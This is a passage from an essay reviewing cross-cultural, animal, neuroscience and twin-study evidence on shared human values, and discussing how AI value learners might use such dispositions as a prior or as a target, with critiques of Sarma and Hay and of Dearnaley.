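People's survey answers can be checked against what they do with money. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum and offers part of it to a second, anonymous player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a first player who had the same motive and expected this would offer almost nothing.

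University students in industrial countries usually offer 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society behaved as purely selfish players would. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

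Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and gained more by working with people outside the family. Machiguenga families have less need for such cooperation than whalers do, because they can largely provide for themselves. An individual's age, sex or wealth predicted little about their offer. In a second round of games, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues again found fairer offers where households bought more of their food, although some societies took part in both rounds.

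These results fit a conditional disposition fairly well, because its trigger (reliance on outsiders) is separate from the value itself. They also fit a simpler explanation, that people apply whatever rule their society has for dividing things. When the researchers ran a related game with the Orma of Kenya, players likened it to *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. If players everywhere looked for the nearest familiar custom, the game measured customs. The 15 societies share only some concern for how others fare or what others will accept, which is consistent with both a 26% offer and a 58% offer.

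### Choosing whom a car should spare

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups differ in features such as age, sex, number or whether they are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). The three strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

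Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their average preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and China. The preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. The main preferences had the same direction in all three clusters, but a carmaker asking how many old people's lives outweigh one young person's would get different answers from different clusters.

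The averages also don't show how individuals choose. If visitors spare the younger group in 75% of otherwise equal cases, each visitor may do so three times out of four, in which case everyone shares the preference. The average would be the same if half of the visitors always spared the young and the other half had no preference and chose at random.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website were volunteers with internet access, and most who gave their details were young men with a college education. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that members of a horticultural population in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several in trolley problems, the older dilemmas on which the Moral Machine draws. So the preference for saving more lives does not seem to be confined to visitors to such websites, although one more community adds only a little evidence.

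### Accidents and intentions

Most people in Western countries blame someone less for an accident than for a deliberate wrong. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, tested how far people elsewhere do the same. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and non-Western. The stories were about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated on a five-point scale how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved, and what others would think of the person who did it.

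Across the ten societies combined, intent multiplied the odds of a judgement one point harsher by five. The effect was largest for theft (a factor of 20) and barely detectable for the food taboo (1.5). Among the societies, it was largest in the two Western samples, from Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine, and not significant overall for the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The effect of intent varied most between societies for theft and hardly at all for the food taboo, though one might have expected the reverse.

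With about 32 people per society, a non-significant result doesn't prove that intentions make no difference there. The anthropologist Dan Sperber raises a deeper objection in a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016). He doubts that words such as "bad person" and "punishment" are close enough in meaning across cultures for the scores to be comparable. The Yasawans judged every act, even poisoning, about equally mildly, and he suspects that many of them thought it polite or correct to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story is also between strangers. Other researchers have reported that Yasawans find stealing from a tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from a fellow villager, which is the kind of local bias that Fessler and colleagues found.

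Replying to Sperber, Barrett accepts that differences in how people understood the stories could explain some or even all of the variation. He defends the study as a trade-off, since researchers cannot collect comparable data from many places and also study each in depth. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but it weakens the claim in the title, because the study shows that people's answers varied but less clearly that their moral judgements did.

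Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. People there believe that it brings disaster even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people suffer for it, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Yet they distinguish between knowing and unknowing offenders, both for incest and for other wrongs. They are thinking about blame and also about a separate danger to society. Without closer study, an outsider might conclude that intentions don't matter to them. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened.

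The ability to take intentions into account is therefore a much better candidate for a shared human trait than the rule that accidents deserve less blame. As with language, everyone may have the ability, but people differ in when they use it. A dispute over how to punish a careless driver is about when to use it.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan pointed out that psychologists relied heavily on subjects from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. In a survey of leading psychology journals that they cited, 96% of subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's people. They also argued that these subjects are often unusual, so researchers cannot treat them as representative of people in general.

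The value surveys cover far more countries, but their respondents are often similar. Researchers collected many of Schwartz and Cieciuch's samples for their own purposes, and in 19 of the 49 the average age was under 25. The Ghanaian sample had only 400 people, compared with 6,867 in the American one, and they answered in English and had an average age of 23. The teachers and students Schwartz and Bardi studied had all spent years in school, and schools spread similar ideas around the world. These surveys could easily overstate how much, for example, a farmer in Niger agrees with a teacher in Lyon.

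The scale used to measure moral reasoning can also introduce bias. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, with appeals to abstract principle at the top. People from collectivist cultures more often appeal to convention, so they scored as less developed. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* rejects that conclusion and treats the supposedly universal scale as Western.

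Statisticians test whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups by checking its measurement invariance. At the lowest level, the same questions cluster together in every group. At the next level, metric invariance, each question is also tied equally strongly to the value it measures. At the strictest level, scalar invariance, people who care equally about something also give it the same score wherever they live. Scalar invariance fails if, for example, the word for "obedient" sounds servile in one language and its speakers therefore give it lower scores than people elsewhere who value obedience just as much.

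Schwartz and Cieciuch found the first two levels, configural and metric invariance, for almost all their values. They did not expect the third, scalar invariance, which researchers rarely achieve with so many groups. Without it, comparing countries' average scores can mislead. Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing the order in which countries rank values. This seems optimistic, because questionnaire wording that lowers a country's score for one value can also lower that value's place in the country's ranking.

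A few badly translated words are unlikely to have produced the broad ranking of values. Schwartz and Bardi note that the questionnaire existed in 39 languages, so each translation in effect used slightly different items, yet the order came out much the same. They also split the items at random into two halves, 20 times, and the value scores from the two halves correlated 0.82 on average. Small differences between particular countries could still be due to translation.

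### Why the averages are alike

Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking partly by human nature and partly by what a society needs to function. Groups need their members to cooperate, first of all in families, so parents everywhere teach helpfulness and honesty early and often. Groups also need people to work and solve problems, which supports self-direction. And they must allow some pleasure and ambition, or people will stop contributing. Schwartz and Bardi present this account as plausible but unconfirmed.

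Much of this explanation of shared values would work even if people had no conserved disposition to be benevolent. A society that failed to teach helpfulness might break up or lose members to its neighbours, and that alone would leave the remaining societies with similar values.

Societies may also share values because they borrowed them from one another. Schwartz and Bardi reasoned that if values spread between neighbours, nations should resemble others in their region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the correlations with the region and with the world differed by only about 0.01. This is evidence against borrowing between neighbours, but not against the worldwide spread of ideas through schools or the major religions. Barrett and colleagues chose small-scale societies partly to avoid this problem.

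Children may help separate these explanations because they have had less time to learn. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports on 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. Their values already had the broad structure and average ranking typical of adults. But all six countries are in Europe or have populations largely descended from European settlers, and even the youngest children had had seven years to learn values from adults.

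## Evidence from animals, brains and heredity

Surveys, however large and even when the subjects are schoolchildren, cannot show whether a shared disposition is conserved by biological inheritance or taught everywhere. Better evidence comes from other species, from how early and reliably the disposition develops, and from the brain mechanisms behind it.

### Testing for conservation

Similar behaviour in two species shows little unless both inherited it from a common ancestor. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, gives the example of a threatened octopus inflating itself and a frightened cat's fur standing on end, which are unrelated ways of looking bigger. According to LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, most invertebrates belong to a separate line of descent and have their own defensive circuits, with no amygdala. Vertebrates,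 by contrast, all have defensive circuits that run through the amygdala, possibly including the lamprey, a jawless fish from a very old lineage. Inheritance from a common ancestor is a much better explanation when many related species share both the behaviour and the part of the brain that controls it.

Early development is also evidence that a disposition is unlearned, because nobody has to teach a toddler to panic when she loses her parents in a crowd. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trait can develop reliably and still depend on other individuals, as the cowbird's song does. Late development doesn't show that a disposition is learned, since sexual desire usually appears more than a decade after birth.

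The most direct test is to intervene in the brain. If stimulating a region produces a behaviour and destroying the region eliminates it, the region is probably part of the mechanism behind the behaviour. If the same intervention has the same effect in rats, cats and people, they probably inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor.

### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp used such interventions to identify seven emotional systems that he thought all mammals share. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest the seven systems as a starting point for AI systems that learn human values.

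| System | What it moves an animal to do |
|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explore, forage and pursue what it needs |
| RAGE | Compete for resources and defend them |
| FEAR | Escape from danger and avoid it |
| LUST | Find a mate and reproduce |
| CARE | Nurture its young |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Cry out when separated and stay in contact with others |
| PLAY | Wrestle and chase, which helps the young to bond and learn social limits |

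*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes much of the evidence. For his dissertation, Panksepp passed electric current into rats' brains and produced two kinds of attack. Stimulation at some sites made a rat attack another rat in apparent anger, while stimulation at others made it bite a mouse quietly, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the current that caused the angry attack and to turn on the current that caused the quiet bite. This matters for a theory of values because the current put the rats in states that they acted to end or prolong, in addition to moving their muscles.

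Other researchers traced RAGE in cats by combining stimulation with lesions, which are deliberate injuries to small areas of the brain. Stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus below it, or the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the midbrain, could provoke aggression. Destroying either of the two lower regions stopped amygdala stimulation from provoking aggression. Aggression provoked by stimulating the periaqueductal grey did not depend on either of the other regions. Cats with small lesions in the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

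The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is so large in humans, seems much less necessary. When researchers removed it from newborn rats, six of eight females later raised litters successfully, and young rats without it played about as much as normal ones. Panksepp's group asked 16 graduate students to watch two young rats and say which one lacked a neocortex, and most got it wrong. A small lesion in the thalamus, which lies beneath the neocortex, had a far larger effect on play, and rats pinned each other 73% less often. Some of the evidence for PANIC/GRIEF is chemical. Low doses of morphine quietened puppies that were crying because they were alone, which led Panksepp to propose that the brain's own opioids help to form social bonds.

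Panksepp (2011) reports in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* that stimulating the corresponding brain regions in people produces strong feelings that match the animals' behaviour. Together with the animal experiments, this is about as strong as evidence of conservation can be.

The evidence is better for some systems than for others, though, and it doesn't establish that there are seven systems. Davis and Montag say researchers need to do much more work to be sure how many distinct feelings there are. Adolphs finds the clearest similarities across species in defence and aggression, whereas parental behaviour varies enormously in its details. He also doubts that the brain's reward pathway, which is central to SEEKING, is an emotion system, because it helps animals learn to pursue almost anything.

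Panksepp's systems also match only a few of the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues looked for in ethnographies. CARE is an obvious basis for helping one's family. RAGE moves an animal to defend what it has, which is different from respecting what others have. Panksepp considered adding social dominance, but he thought the evidence insufficient and treated dominance as acquired behaviour. His list therefore provides no direct basis for respecting superiors.

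### Whether the circuits are emotions

LeDoux, who did much of the early work on the amygdala's role in learned responses to threats, thinks people have inherited a "defensive survival circuit" rather than a fear circuit. In his account, information about a threat goes both to the amygdala, which controls freezing, fleeing and changes in the body, and to the cortex, which assembles the conscious experience of fear. In experiments he cites, threatening images shown too briefly for people to notice activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses, but the participants didn't report feeling afraid.

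Panksepp held that the feeling itself arises below the cortex. He argued that if the cortex produced it, stimulating the cortex should be the easiest way to reward or punish an animal, and the opposite is true. Davis and Montag add the case of a man who kept a full range of emotions after disease destroyed his amygdala and much of his cortex, including all of the insula, which many researchers associate with feelings. LeDoux could answer that a rat's efforts to turn off a current show only that the current controls its behaviour. But *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* points out that he treats people's verbal reports as the only reliable evidence of emotion, a standard that babies cannot meet.

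The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett departs further from Panksepp. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* summarises her theory of constructed emotion, in which the brain interprets sensations from the body and the world using concepts learned from experience and from other people. A pounding heart might be felt as fear in one setting and excitement in another. If she is right, fear and anger as people know them are partly cultural products, even if the bodily responses are ancient.

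The dispute has narrowed but isn't settled. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* reports that most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, meaning states that prepare them to act, and disagree mainly about feelings. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objects that Barrett's theory isn't built on rewards and punishments, which he thinks give emotions their role in setting goals.

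In September 2026 Adolphs proposed separating emotional states from the concepts people have of them and from conscious experience. He describes a patient, S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She could explain what fear is and what causes it, but she handled snakes without showing fear and seemed not to feel it. Adolphs concludes that the states depend on subcortical circuits and the concepts on the cortex, and that Barrett's theory is about the concepts. The distinction is helpful, but Barrett presents her theory as one of emotions themselves and would presumably reject that limit.

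The proposal about human values can be assessed without settling whether LeDoux or Panksepp is right. Both hold that biological inheritance has conserved a tendency to flee from threats, and Panksepp adds that it has conserved a raw feeling too. Neither claims that the subcortical circuits contain the judgement that a soldier who runs away is a coward.

### Cucumbers and grapes

Fairness is a harder test because it involves a comparison with others. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment in which pairs of capuchin monkeys traded tokens with an experimenter for food. When both received cucumber, they usually traded. When one saw her partner get a grape, which capuchins much prefer, she more often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal inferred that capuchins object to getting less than others, which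 researchers call disadvantageous inequity aversion. Advantageous inequity aversion is an objection to getting more than others.

The result came from five females. A simpler explanation is that a monkey that has just seen a grape may be disappointed with cucumber no matter who gets the grape. To test this, experimenters put the grape in an empty cage, or held it up and then gave both animals cucumber.

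The later results listed in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) are inconsistent. Of the five capuchin studies analysed, two found the effect, two did not, and one found it only under some conditions. Of six chimpanzee studies, one found it, three did not, one found it only in males, and one only in females. Kea, a species of parrot, showed no effect.

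Ritov and colleagues asked for the original data from 30 studies and received enough to analyse 23, which included 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. They estimated how much each condition changed the odds that an animal would refuse. In the table below, an odds ratio of 1 means no change, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | All species | Capuchins |
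|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

The bottom row matters most because it separates inequity from disappointment. Across all species, giving the better food to a partner had no effect beyond that of showing it. Disappointment had a clear effect in the full sample.

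The intervals for capuchins alone are wide, and the data fit either no effect of inequity or twice the odds of refusal. So the title's "no evidence" is accurate, but it doesn't prove that capuchins don't care what others get. The analysis also left out tasks in which animals cooperate to get food, where fairness might matter most. It left out dogs, for which researchers have often reported inequity aversion, because those experiments usually count how many times a dog obeys a command before it stops. Missing data are a smaller worry, since only one of the seven missing studies had a positive result.

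People do respond to the comparison itself. In similar experiments with humans, seeing someone else get the better reward had an effect beyond disappointment. In every culture studied, children as young as four will give something up to avoid getting less than another child. But the motive isn't purely social. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment where adults playing the ultimatum game rejected many unequal offers from a computer, though fewer than from a person.

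Human inequity aversion could therefore have evolved after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and biological inheritance could have conserved it since then. The definitions don't require monkeys to have it. But if no living relative has the trait, homology can't be used to show that it is conserved, and the case rests mostly on evidence from early development. Children have heard a good deal about sharing by age four, so they may have learned the aversion rather than inherited it.

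Their objections also fall short of a concern for fairness. A child who protests at getting the smaller slice of cake may be happy with the larger one. The disposition to refuse the larger slice appears to depend more on culture, according to *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*. People usually have this disposition in mind when they praise someone as fair.

### What twins reveal

Twin studies may be a more direct way to find out which values are inherited. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

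In *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, for example, scores for cooperativeness correlated 0.59 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. The difference, 0.19, reflects half the effect of genes, so genes account for 2 × 0.19, or 38%, of the variation. The twins' shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the identical twins' similarity (0.59 − 0.38, or 21%). The remaining 41% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

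Heritability estimates for values are similar. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports earlier estimates for conservatism of 65% in men and 45% in women, and of 56% from twins raised in separate homes. One study found signs of genetic influence only after the age of 20. *The winding roads to adulthood* gives an estimate of 53% for concern about the environment. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, examined genes directly, using a score that combines variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. The score's relation to people's values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle, as one would expect if the same genetic differences made neighbouring values stronger and opposite values weaker.

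None of this shows that conservatism or environmental concern is a conserved human value because, as with Ramsey's fir trees, heritability concerns only differences. If people do not differ in the genes relevant to a trait, its heritability is zero, however much the trait depends on genes. Suppose everyone has the same genes for responding to a crying baby. The strength of their responses averages 100, with a standard deviation of 5 that comes entirely from experience. The variance is 5², or 25, and none of it is genetic, so heritability is zero. If one person in a hundred instead has a genetic variant that removes the response and scores about 0, the variant adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, to the variance. Heritability then rises to 99 ÷ 124, or about 80%, even though the other 99 people respond as before.

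Tooby and Cosmides would expect the first situation for a complex adaptation, since they think its genetic basis must be largely the same in everyone. High heritability doesn't rule out a shared disposition, because everyone can have the disposition but inherit it in different strengths. But heritability is evidence about why people disagree, and supporting the proposal requires evidence about what they have in common.

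The estimates also apply only to the populations studied. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, point out that twin studies of well-being compare people within countries and leave out differences between national averages. Twin studies of values have the same limitation. Even if a Norwegian study found that genes explained half of the variation in attitudes to obedience, it would not show why Pakistanis and Australians differ in those attitudes.

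### From care to whom to care for

The dispositions with the best evidence of conservation are old and shared with other mammals. *From emotional signals to symbols* places SEEKING first among Panksepp's emotional systems and describes RAGE, FEAR and LUST as common to social and non-social vertebrates. These dispositions are also coarse. FEAR moves an animal away from danger, but people learn to fear examinations, hell and nuclear war. According to *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling*, the systems are only weakly linked to objects at the start of childhood, and personal and cultural experience supplies the links.

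CARE shows how much those links matter. A rat mother will usually look after another rat's pup that turns up in her nest. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of birth and butts other lambs away. Both mothers care for young, but they differ in which young they accept, so even among mammals the motive does not determine who benefits.

The question is harder for people because they have so many possible answers. Suppose a flood leaves a woman with one spare room, and both her cousin and a family of strangers with a baby ask for it. CARE may well explain why the baby's crying upsets her, but it doesn't settle whether a cousin's claim comes before a greater need. She may get a different answer from her neighbours, her priest and the law.

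A defender of the proposal could reply that evolution has supplied a ranking, with one's own children at the top. That is plausible, since parental care evolved because it helped offspring survive, and the local bias that Fessler and colleagues found in all seven societies they studied might be an extension of that care. But a bias towards people nearby could equally come from living among them and depending on them, and nobody has traced it to a shared neural mechanism, as researchers have done for rage. The ranking is also incomplete, since it doesn't place a second cousin above or below a close friend, or determine how much a stranger's child should count.

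Panksepp attributed these wider concerns largely to learning. He thought other animals had some morality, but he said that human empathy and "felt principles of justice" develop through social experience, and he saw no data showing that the higher mental abilities involved are built into the brain. People who disagree about how many refugees to admit can all have the same conserved capacity to care, and evidence for that capacity gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

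## What the definitions would give a value learner

An AI system could use a description of shared human dispositions as its prior, a set of starting assumptions that it revises as it learns about particular people. Or it could use the description as its target, which is what it should end up representing or pursuing. Suppose the description includes a strong wish to provide for one's children, and the system is helping a widower who wants to leave everything to a donkey sanctuary rather than to his children. If the description is only a prior, the system will conclude after enough evidence that he cares less than most people about what his children inherit. If it is the target, the system may keep assuming that he values their inheritance and treat his instructions as a mistake.

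Whether a value learner uses the conserved dispositions as a prior or as a target matters because the dispositions with the best evidence are coarse. A coarse prior can still save the learner time, since later evidence fills in the details, but nothing fills in the details of a target.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the AI should follow. A preference here is typically a rater's choice between two answers from a language model, and the rater may be another model.

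These figures partly reflect how the reviewers chose their sample. They started from four influential papers about training AI systems with human preferences or feedback, then looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited those four, so preferences were likely to dominate. Some of the judgements were also difficult. The reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and only 54% of the time on whether it treated all value as a single dimension. But the basic complaint seems fair. By default, a system trained on preferences is aimed at whatever its raters tend to choose. In one of the four starting papers, the researchers acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

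### Starting from what mammals share

Sarma and Hay propose using shared dispositions as a value learner's prior, or starting assumptions. They divide what people call human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. Only the mammalian values, for which they rely on Panksepp's emotional systems, go into the prior. The system then refines the prior by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. They want a more accurate prior because a system that acts while it is still learning can do harm, and such a prior may let it learn from fewer examples.

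They call many cultural values "derived entities". They think an AI system might learn these values as a child learns her culture's food rituals, without living through the history that produced them. They imagine giving a system with mammalian motives the world's literature, films and online news to analyse, and expect its model to include the subtler things people care about. To test when the technology is good enough, they suggest inferring goals from large collections of video and comparing the results for people, other mammals, non-mammals and different human cultures.

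One of Sarma and Hay's own examples shows how much culture has to supply. A household robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, and cooks it. A mammalian prior might have led the robot to expect that people form attachments, perhaps even to animals, but it would not have specified which animals. Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm the same creature may be both companion and food. Calling the family's attitude "derived" is reasonable if it means older motives helped produce it. But nobody could deduce from those motives that this family loves its rabbit and eats lamb, so the robot would have to learn that from the family.

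Sarma and Hay borrow a distinction between values and positions from negotiation theory to explain why cultures that seem opposed might be reconcilable. For example, two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one wants Indian food while the other wants Italian. Their positions conflict, but the first likes spicy food and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be like this, and that a more intelligent system could find solutions that people have missed.

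That is a good reason to look for the wish behind a demand, but the example works because the wishes for spice and noodles are compatible. If one friend wants a steak and the other cannot bear to sit with anyone eating meat, identifying their values only makes the conflict clearer. Sharing the same basic motives doesn't make conflicts solvable either. If Panksepp is right, all mammals have the emotional systems on his list, and they still fight over food and mates.

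Sarma and Hay do not always limit mammalian values to the modest role of a prior. They describe desirable behaviour in an AI system as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition", and say that values produced by historical accident might or might not persist in it, depending partly on whether those values would still be meaningful once other problems had been solved. If a system stopped helping a family prepare food for their dead ancestors because no mammalian motive required it, the system would be using mammalian values as its target, even if its designers had intended them only as a prior.

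### How far to trust the typical value

A prior needs to include how much people differ, as well as what is typical. Suppose researchers measure how much weight people give to obeying their parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.7. One woman actually gives it a weight of 0.2. Each observation of her behaviour is a noisy measure of that weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and ten observations average 0.2.

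If the prior and the noise both follow a bell curve, the learner's best estimate is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the precisions of the prior and the evidence, where precision is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. The table compares a learner that assumes people differ little with one that assumes they differ a lot.

| | Narrow prior (standard deviation 0.1) | Wide prior (standard deviation 0.3) |
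|---|---|---|
| Precision of the prior | 1 ÷ 0.1² = 100 | 1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11 |
| Precision of ten observations | 10 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 111 | 10 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 111 |
| Share of the estimate that comes from the prior | 47% | 9% |
| Estimate after ten observations | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Observations needed to bring the estimate down to 0.25 | 81 | 9 |

The narrow prior is better for a typical person. If a man's true weight is 0.7 and the first observation of him is 0.4, the learner with the narrow prior estimates 0.67 and the other estimates 0.55. Which prior is better overall depends on how much people really differ. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, practically nobody has a weight as low as 0.2, but if it is 0.3, about one person in 20 does. In that more varied population, the narrow prior is overconfident, and after ten observations a learner would do worse with it than with no prior. Its estimate would typically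 be wrong by about 0.15, while simply averaging the observations would give an error of less than 0.1.

A prior with a standard deviation of zero would stay at 0.7 whatever the woman did, so the learner would in effect treat the typical value as its target.

This makes some definitions of human nature more useful to a learner than others. Machery's definition would produce a list of typical traits, which might include obedience to parents but would not record how widely people differ over it. Ramsey's account describes how traits are distributed, which is the information the learner needs. Similarly, a learner could use Curry and colleagues' evidence to expect that people put a positive weight on helping their family, but not to estimate how large that weight is or how much it varies.

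The shape of the distribution matters too. Suppose 70% of people give obedience a weight of 0.9 and the other 30% give it 0.2. The average is 0.69, but nobody is near it. After a single observation of 0.2, a learner given the two-group distribution could assign an 87% probability to the woman belonging to the second group. A learner using a bell curve centred on 0.7 would instead predict that people like her are rare.

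Conditional dispositions could improve a prior by explaining some of the variation. If people who grow up in danger reliably give more weight to obedience, the learner can start with a higher estimate of that weight for them. Knowing someone's nationality would often help less. If 10% of the variation in a value lay between countries, as in the earlier illustration, knowing a person's country would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.3 to about 0.28.

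### Evolved dispositions as the target

Dearnaley would have AI learn the dispositions that humans share. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* imagines AI systems that are already aligned well enough to want to learn human values, and that ask their makers what "human values" means. He answers that they are humans' evolved adaptations about which outcomes to prefer. These range from liking flowers and mild temperatures to the compromises that let people live together. As an example of a compromise, he says he might want all the money in every bank vault, but most of it isn't his, and the rest of society will punish him if he tries to take it.

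He admits that evolutionary psychology cannot yet describe these adaptations well enough to align an AI system, and that much of it might be plausible but untested stories. He claims that researchers can use the definition to work out what they need to find out. This is a fair defence, since a target can be clear before anyone knows how to reach it, but a learner could not use the target until the science had improved a great deal.

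The target would be incomplete even then, because Dearnaley thinks shared moral intuitions provide only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose nearly everyone ranks a free society and a close-knit society above a famine, and a famine above human extinction, but people disagree about which society is better. Without ties, there are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and only two fit the shared judgments. Those judgments exclude the other 22, including every ranking that favours extinction, but they don't settle whether the free society is better than the close-knit one.

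A utility function gives every outcome a number, and on this view an AI system that maximises one could use any function compatible with the partial ordering. But functions that rank outcomes identically can lead a system to take very different risks. One might score a thriving society at 100, a famine at 90 and extinction at 0, while another scores the famine at 10. If the choice were between a certain famine and a coin toss between thriving and extinction, a system with the first function would choose the famine (90 against an expected 50), and a system with the second would toss the coin (50 against 10). Dearnaley would rule out the second function, because he regards extinction as almost the worst possible outcome and recommends putting survival ahead of flourishing. He is probably right that most people would agree, but their agreement would be about how much worse extinction is than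 famine, and an ordering does not contain that information.

The definition also needs a threshold for what counts as shared, and a bare majority would not work. Suppose a third of people rank three policies in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they are not an ordering of any kind. Requiring agreement from more than two thirds of people rules out cycles of three outcomes, and requiring more than 90% rules out cycles of up to ten. Dearnaley refers to a "great majority", and in a comment he considers the possibility that 96–98% of people share the relevant genes, but he doesn't decide what to do about the rest. A threshold that high would avoid most cycles, but few political questions would meet it.

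A definition can leave questions open where people disagree, but an AI system still has to act. One commenter on the essay objected that values should at least let someone make a decision, and that politics suggests people split about evenly over values that individuals can't satisfy separately. Dearnaley regards the open questions as design choices that different societies can settle to suit their circumstances. This works if each society can follow its own answer, but it doesn't tell a system what to do when two societies disagree about a river they share, or when one society is divided.

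His conditional clauses reduce the gaps but raise two problems. One of his clauses says that people give more weight to social cohesion after a youth spent in danger. A grandmother who lived through a war and her grandson who did not could each have the weighting that the clause predicts, and a system deciding whether to support a curfew in their town would still have to choose between them. A powerful AI system could also make society safer or more dangerous, which would influence the values the next generation formed, and the clause does not specify which conditions the system ought to bring about.

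Dearnaley does address whose interests count, arguing that social animals have an intuition of fairness under which every member of the group counts, and that in a world of global trade the group is all of humanity, with some concern for pets. A commenter replied that deriving values from evolutionary psychology is more likely to lead to tribalism. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the African savannah, but argued that the habit of assuming small tribes has become maladaptive and that people with nuclear weapons would be wise to treat the whole species as their tribe.

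That is sensible advice, but the wide circle of concern comes from his reasoning about nuclear weapons, not from the conserved disposition. The local bias that Fessler and colleagues found would favor a narrower circle. Ritov and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiments also makes the support from other species weaker than Dearnaley suggests when he says that several social primates have an intuition of fairness.

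Dearnaley's largest concession concerns values that no longer suit people's circumstances. Humans evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and many people now become ill from eating too much. He expects AI systems to ask whether they should respect this taste, the tastes people would have if they had evolved in the modern environment, or some compromise. They might instead develop better weight-loss drugs. He says that evolutionary psychology does not really answer the question, but observes that societies let people do as they like when little is at stake and use warnings and social pressure when the stakes are higher. Where there is no easy fix, he falls back on a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he set out to replace, adding only that the idealised people should also be "more evolved", up to a point. When a commenter pointed out the continuity, he accepted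 that his subtitle, "an Alternative Proposal to CEV", was an oversimplification.

### Values as learned concepts and competing mechanisms

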